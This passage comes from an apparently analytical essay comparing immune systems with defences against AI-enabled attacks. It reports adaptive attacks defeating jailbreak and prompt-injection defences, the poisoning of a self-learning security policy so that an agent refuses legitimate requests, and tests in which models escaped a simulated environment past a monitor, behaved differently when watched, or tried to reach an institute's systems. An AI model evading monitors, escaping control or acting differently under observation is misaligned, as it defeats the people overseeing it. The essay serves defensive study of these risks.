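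The harm from missed attacks and false alarms is also hard to estimate. A false alarm may make people trust a defence less, much as some campaigns to inoculate people against misinformation may make them doubt true news. Whoever sets the threshold for an alarm seldom bears the harm from both kinds of error. A security company may lose customers after a missed attack but hardly notice the small firms whose payments it wrongly blocks, so it will tend to choose a sensitive setting. A university that fears lawsuits from students may choose a less sensitive one. Requiring the security company to compensate firms for wrongful blocks would make it take their losses into account.

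## Opponents that adapt and first attacks that cannot be survived

A householder can set a smoke detector's threshold once, because fires don't change to avoid detection. Microbes and tumours change in ways that defeat the immune system, and people who use AI to attack can change their methods on purpose.

### How microbes and tumours defeat immunity

Most of the tactics that defeat an immune system have a counterpart in attacks that use AI:

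| Tactic | In the body | In an AI-enabled attack |
|---|---|---|
| Changing antigens | Influenza's surface proteins mutate, so old antibodies bind less well | An AI model rewrites a scam for every recipient |
| Hiding | Herpes simplex lies dormant in nerve cells and makes few proteins that T cells could detect | An AI agent behaves normally until it has wider permissions |
| Suppressing the response | Some tumours carry PD-L1, a protein that inhibits T cells | An intruder switches off logs or floods analysts with false alarms |
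| Infecting the defence | HIV infects helper T cells, which support the rest of the response | An attacker takes over the model that monitors other models |

HIV combines several of these tactics. It mutates so fast that new variants keep escaping existing antibodies, and it leaves dormant copies of its genes in long-lived cells. It also destroys the helper T cells that the immune system needs to fight it, and almost nobody recovers without treatment.

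Security software is a similarly tempting target because it has access to so much. In 2020, investigators found that spies had hidden malicious code in updates to Orion, a program that organisations used to monitor their networks. Up to 18,000 customers had installed the infected updates.

Tumours change under attack too. Immune cells kill the tumour cells they recognise, which leaves the others to multiply. Cancer researchers call this immunoediting, and *Tumor-infiltrating lymphocytes and tumor-associated macrophages in cancer immunoediting* describes three phases:

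1. Elimination: immune cells destroy abnormal cells as they arise.
2. Equilibrium: some abnormal cells survive, and the immune system contains them without removing them. The cells it recognises poorly leave the most descendants.
3. Escape: those descendants grow into a tumour that the immune system no longer controls.

According to *Human biomarker navigator*, tumour cells in the last phase may display fewer antigens, carry more PD-L1 and attract regulatory T cells. *Tumor immunotherapy* cites work from 2002 showing that tumours which developed without a working immune system provoke a stronger immune response than similar tumours that developed under immune attack.

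A spam filter can shape fraud in the same way. Suppose criminals try 1,000 versions of an email and the filter blocks 950. If they model all their later emails on the 50 that got through, the filter's catch rate could fall from 95 per cent to nearly zero even though the filter hasn't changed. Its operator would see fewer alarms and might conclude that fraud had declined. A developer who trains an AI model until its monitor stops raising alarms has a similar problem. This is a good reason to check the model with a different method, as Reis and La Cava advise.

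### Original antigenic sin

Immune memory can also misdirect a response. The American virologist Thomas Francis Jr. proposed this in 1960 and called it original antigenic sin. Adults who are exposed to a new strain of influenza tend to make many antibodies against the strain they caught in childhood and fewer against the new one, according to *Mechanisms Underlying the Induction of Immunological Imprinting by RNA Viruses*. Memory cells that partly fit the new strain respond quickly, so new lymphocytes that fit it better may never multiply much.

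Immunologists now usually call this immune imprinting, and it isn't always harmful. An old antibody that binds to a feature both strains share gives useful protection. *Immune Imprinting Across Respiratory Virus Infection, Vaccination, and Passive Immunization* (Szuster-Ciesielska, 2026) distinguishes that benefit from the bias towards the first strain, which it finds generally doesn't improve protection. Vaccines can partly correct this bias. Updated COVID-19 boosters redirect some of the response towards newer variants but don't erase the effects of earlier exposures (*COVID-19 mRNA vaccines*).

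Organisations can develop a similar bias. A company whose first serious attack was ransomware may train its analysts to look for encrypted files and payment demands, and they may then overlook an intruder who quietly copies data. The old training still helps if both intruders break in the same way. Reviewers should therefore list what is different about a new incident before applying an old rule to it.

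### Attackers who study the defence

Viruses mutate at random, and a tumour's adaptations usually die with the patient. But a human attacker can read a published description of a defence, practise on a copy of it, tell others what works and wait to attack until a weekend, when few people are on duty. A capable AI agent could do much of this too.

Tests of AI defences often leave out attackers who adapt. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, adapting their attacks to each one. The original papers reported that almost no attacks succeeded against most of these defences, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them. Against two of the defences, a standard set of attacks had success rates as low as 1 per cent, while adapted attacks succeeded more than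 95 per cent of the time. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites another 2025 study in which adapted attacks succeeded more than 50 per cent of the time against all eight defences tested. The low attack success rates reported for AgentAntibody may therefore be higher for attacks adapted to it.

Nasr and colleagues assumed that attackers had plenty of computing power and didn't try to measure how hard each defence was to break. A defence that an expert team can beat may still stop most criminals. Some models have also become harder to break. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, got past the safeguards of every system it tested, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. But the time its testers needed to find a general way round a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between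 model generations.

Some newer models also resist attacks that defeated older ones. In *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026), an automated attacker got past an older model's best prompt-based defence within 50 attempts, but failed in all 900 attempts against Claude Sonnet 5. Different AI models generated the attempts in the two tests, so the results are not strictly comparable.

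#### Teaching a defence the wrong lesson

A defence that learns from attacks can let attackers influence what it learns. Noor and Jiang (2026), in *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*, studied a system called SED, which writes itself a new rule after an attack on an AI agent succeeds. They staged one attack that added an outsider to a private channel in a workplace chat program. SED often responded with a rule that treated adding people as dangerous in general. The agent then completed only 18 of 50 legitimate requests to add or invite someone, compared with all 50 when SED hadn't been exposed to the attack.

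The agent still handled unrelated tasks normally, and SED still blocked the original type of attack in all 60 trials. The attack caused autoimmunity without weakening the defence, which would suit an attacker who only wants to stop a company from working.

The weakness has limits. Five more direct attempts to corrupt SED's rules or judgement failed, and several newer models resisted the initial attack, so SED had nothing to learn from. But SED also wrote over-broad rules when nobody was attacking, because it sometimes mistook legitimate actions for harmful ones. Noor and Jiang reduced this problem by testing each proposed rule on invented legitimate requests. In ten runs, this check found ten over-broad rules and narrowed nine.

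#### Models that are harder to monitor

Defenders can learn only from attacks they notice. AI monitors usually review an agent's actions and written reasoning (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). AISI's full report from December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), found that many of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

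凤凰网's news summary *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about 6 minutes. It also reports a test in which AISI told models to break out of a weakly protected simulated environment while a monitor watched only their actions. Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed in 45 per cent of its attempts, compared with under 15 per cent for earlier models.

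The 45 per cent figure excludes the 64 per cent of trials in which the model refused to try, so the model escaped unnoticed in about 16 per cent of all trials. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions. AISI had also turned off the model's safeguards. The test therefore measures what a model can do when told to, and can't show how often it would try on its own.

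The trend will probably continue. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent.

### The argument from first exposure

Adaptive immunity evolved in species that could lose many members to a new disease and survive. Humanity has only one global civilisation, so nobody would be left to learn from an attack that destroyed it.

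Even a small risk adds up if each attack is of a new kind. Suppose each new kind of catastrophic attack has a 5 per cent chance of ending civilisation. The chance of surviving 20 of them is 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 36 per cent. Lessons from one attack improve those odds only if they apply to later ones.

Virgin-soil epidemics, which strike populations that have never met a disease, show how deadly a first encounter can be. The Indigenous population of the Americas fell by an estimated 75 to 95 per cent after Europeans arrived (Collen, Johar and colleagues, 2022, *The immunogenetic impact of European colonization in the Americas*). Imported diseases such as smallpox and measles killed many people, but researchers still disagree about how much of the decline these diseases caused.

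The historian David Jones argues that explaining the deaths simply by "no immunity" hides what the colonists did. War, forced movement, hunger and exhaustion made people more likely to die of an infection, and he thinks we probably cannot know how much the lack of previous exposure contributed on its own. UBC Press' *Beyond Germs* adds that these conditions also kept populations from recovering. Even diseases that a society has known for generations can be deadly in wartime. Smallpox killed about 40 per cent of the Union soldiers who caught it in the American Civil War, according to Origins' *Early American Contagions*.

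*Rapid mortality transition of Pacific Islands in the 19th century* (Penman, Gupta and Shanks, 2016) describes island populations that lost between 20 and 70 per cent of their people in one event and never suffered a similar crash again. A mathematical model could reproduce this pattern without any genetic change, so the islanders' isolation is a better explanation than inherited weakness. The death toll was high partly because most adults fell ill at the same time, leaving few people to nurse them.

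The best measurements come from *Mortality from contact-related epidemics among indigenous populations in Greater Amazonia* (Walker, Sattenspiel and Hill, 2015), which compiled records of 117 epidemics in 59 societies between 1875 and 2008. On average, an epidemic killed 25 per cent of a society within a year, but the figure ranged from under 1 to 97 per cent. The death rate roughly halved with every 19 years since first peaceful contact, though individual epidemics varied widely around that trend.

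Medical care greatly improved survival. In 1978, missionaries and anthropologists gave antibiotics and food to a newly contacted band of 25 Northern Ache people in Paraguay, and only one died from the contact. Dozens of Yora people in Peru died within a few weeks after the missionaries caring for them went on leave.

A first encounter is therefore much less deadly if people have food, care and safety. But the Ache received help from outsiders who already knew the diseases and weren't ill. If an attack affected the whole world at once, there would be no outsiders to help.

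### Four conditions for learned defence

Learning from attacks works well if four conditions hold:

- Survival: the defenders survive the first attack and can still respond.
- Recurrence: similar attacks happen often enough for the memory to be useful and to last.
- Resemblance: later attacks share something with earlier ones that a defender can recognise.
- Speed: defenders learn faster than attackers change.

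The Pacific island of Rotuma shows what can happen when a disease returns too rarely. Measles killed about 13 per cent of the island's people in 1911. *Extreme mortality during a historical measles outbreak on Rotuma* (Cant, Shanks and colleagues, 2024) treats this as the island's first encounter with the disease. But *A Recent Epidemic of Measles at Rotuma* (1913) reports that people over 45 were only lightly affected, and that a late chief had remembered measles spreading through the island when he was a boy. If he remembered correctly, the earlier outbreak had given older people immunity that lasted for decades, but anyone born after it was unprotected.

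A small formula shows why speed matters. If attackers change their method every T days and defenders need L days to learn each new one, the learned defence works for

1 − L/T

of the time, and never if L is as long as T. With L at 7 days, it works 77 per cent of the time against attackers who change monthly and 30 per cent against those who change every 10 days. It doesn't work at all against attackers who change every 5 days.

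The main threats from AI meet these conditions to very different degrees:

| Threat | Survival | Recurrence | Resemblance | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Usually | Constant | Often | Mixed |
| Persuasion | Nearly always | Constant | Techniques recur, but claims change | Doubtful |
| Engineered pathogen | Not assured | Rare | Uncertain | Too slow for the first wave |
| Loss of control over AI | Likely for small failures, not assured for large ones | Small failures recur | Uncertain | Uncertain |

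Cyberattacks fit the immune model best, because most victims survive and attackers reuse methods that work. The fit is weakest on speed, because attackers can exploit a new flaw within days while many organisations take months to install the patch. An attack that disabled electricity, payments and communications in many countries at once might also fail the condition that victims survive the first attack, since defenders need all three services to organise a response.

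A single attempt at persuasion rarely threatens a society's survival, and defenders have many to study. However, people who have been misled usually don't know it, so they rarely report the successful attacks, from which defenders would learn most. A chatbot can also change its argument within seconds, whereas a public campaign to counter it takes weeks to prepare.

An engineered pathogen is the clearest case where learning could come too late. *Impact of antigenic evolution and original antigenic sin on SARS-CoV-2 immunity* dates the start of mass vaccination against COVID-19 to December 2020, about a year after the virus appeared. That was very fast for a vaccine, but a more lethal virus could have killed a great many people in that time. Someone designing a pathogen could also try to make it unlike those existing vaccines cover.

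Losing control over AI is harder to judge. Companies survived the July break-in at Hugging Face and learned from it, and more small failures are likely. But if nobody could stop a system, defenders might never get to apply what they had learned. Small failures may also be a poor guide to large ones. 凤凰网 reports AISI's finding that models sometimes behave differently when someone is monitoring them, so the failures that defenders see may not be typical.

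### Preparing before the first attack

Defenders can learn from simulated attacks instead of always waiting for real ones, as Sun and colleagues propose, provided the simulations are realistic. In AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026), the same monitor missed between 0.2 and 23 per cent of successful attacks, depending on how the testers had generated them. A developer who reported only the lowest figure would give a false impression of safety. AISI regards showing that simulated attacks resemble real ones as an unsolved problem.

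Near misses help only if somebody notices them, reports them and changes something. In one AISI test, a model ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's own systems. It set off an AISI security alert and did no damage. In August 2026, the institute reported a more serious incident, in which agents had acted against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest tests, restricted internet access and began to monitor tests as they ran, then resumed most of the paused tests about two months later. Many organisations couldn't respond this way, because they would miss the warning. In *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, Verma (2026) argues that the ability to detect a loss of control hasn't kept up with what AI can do.

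Vaccines made in advance can replace a dangerous first exposure with a safe one. Their makers must correctly guess what the attack will look like, or at least some feature it can't easily do without. The vaccines also need testing, because a rule broad enough to cover unknown attacks may block legitimate work, as AgentAntibody's prewritten records did on one benchmark. Against engineered pathogens, researchers could prepare vaccines for whole families of viruses, but factories and trial sites would also have to be ready, and governments would have to pay for them even in years without an attack.

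Barriers that need no learning are the best protection when a first attack would do too much harm for defenders to wait and learn from it. Examples include clean indoor air, offline backups and limits on what an AI agent can do without approval. They work best when they don't depend on recognising the attack. In *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026), a filter that looked for suspicious wording gave no protection once an attacker adapted to it. A check that ignored wording and examined which actions had taken place let no attacks through, though the margin of error allows a true rate of up to 1.3 per cent.

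A barrier also has to work all the time. After a measles epidemic elsewhere in Fiji in 1875, the authorities stationed a medical officer on Rotuma to check new arrivals for infectious diseases, but the officer was on leave when two people with measles landed in 1911. Quarantine did keep smallpox out of much of the Pacific. Penman and colleagues attribute this partly to the disease's distinctive rash, which made it easy to see who was infected. An AI agent with harmful aims, however, may look like any other agent.

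A successful barrier leaves the people behind it without immunity. In 1918, strict quarantine kept pandemic influenza out of American Samoa, while neighbouring Western Samoa lost about a fifth of its population. But some other places that the pandemic missed, such as Niue and the Marshall Islands, had deadly influenza epidemics decades later. Defenders therefore need to use the time a barrier gives them to develop a vaccine or another specific remedy.
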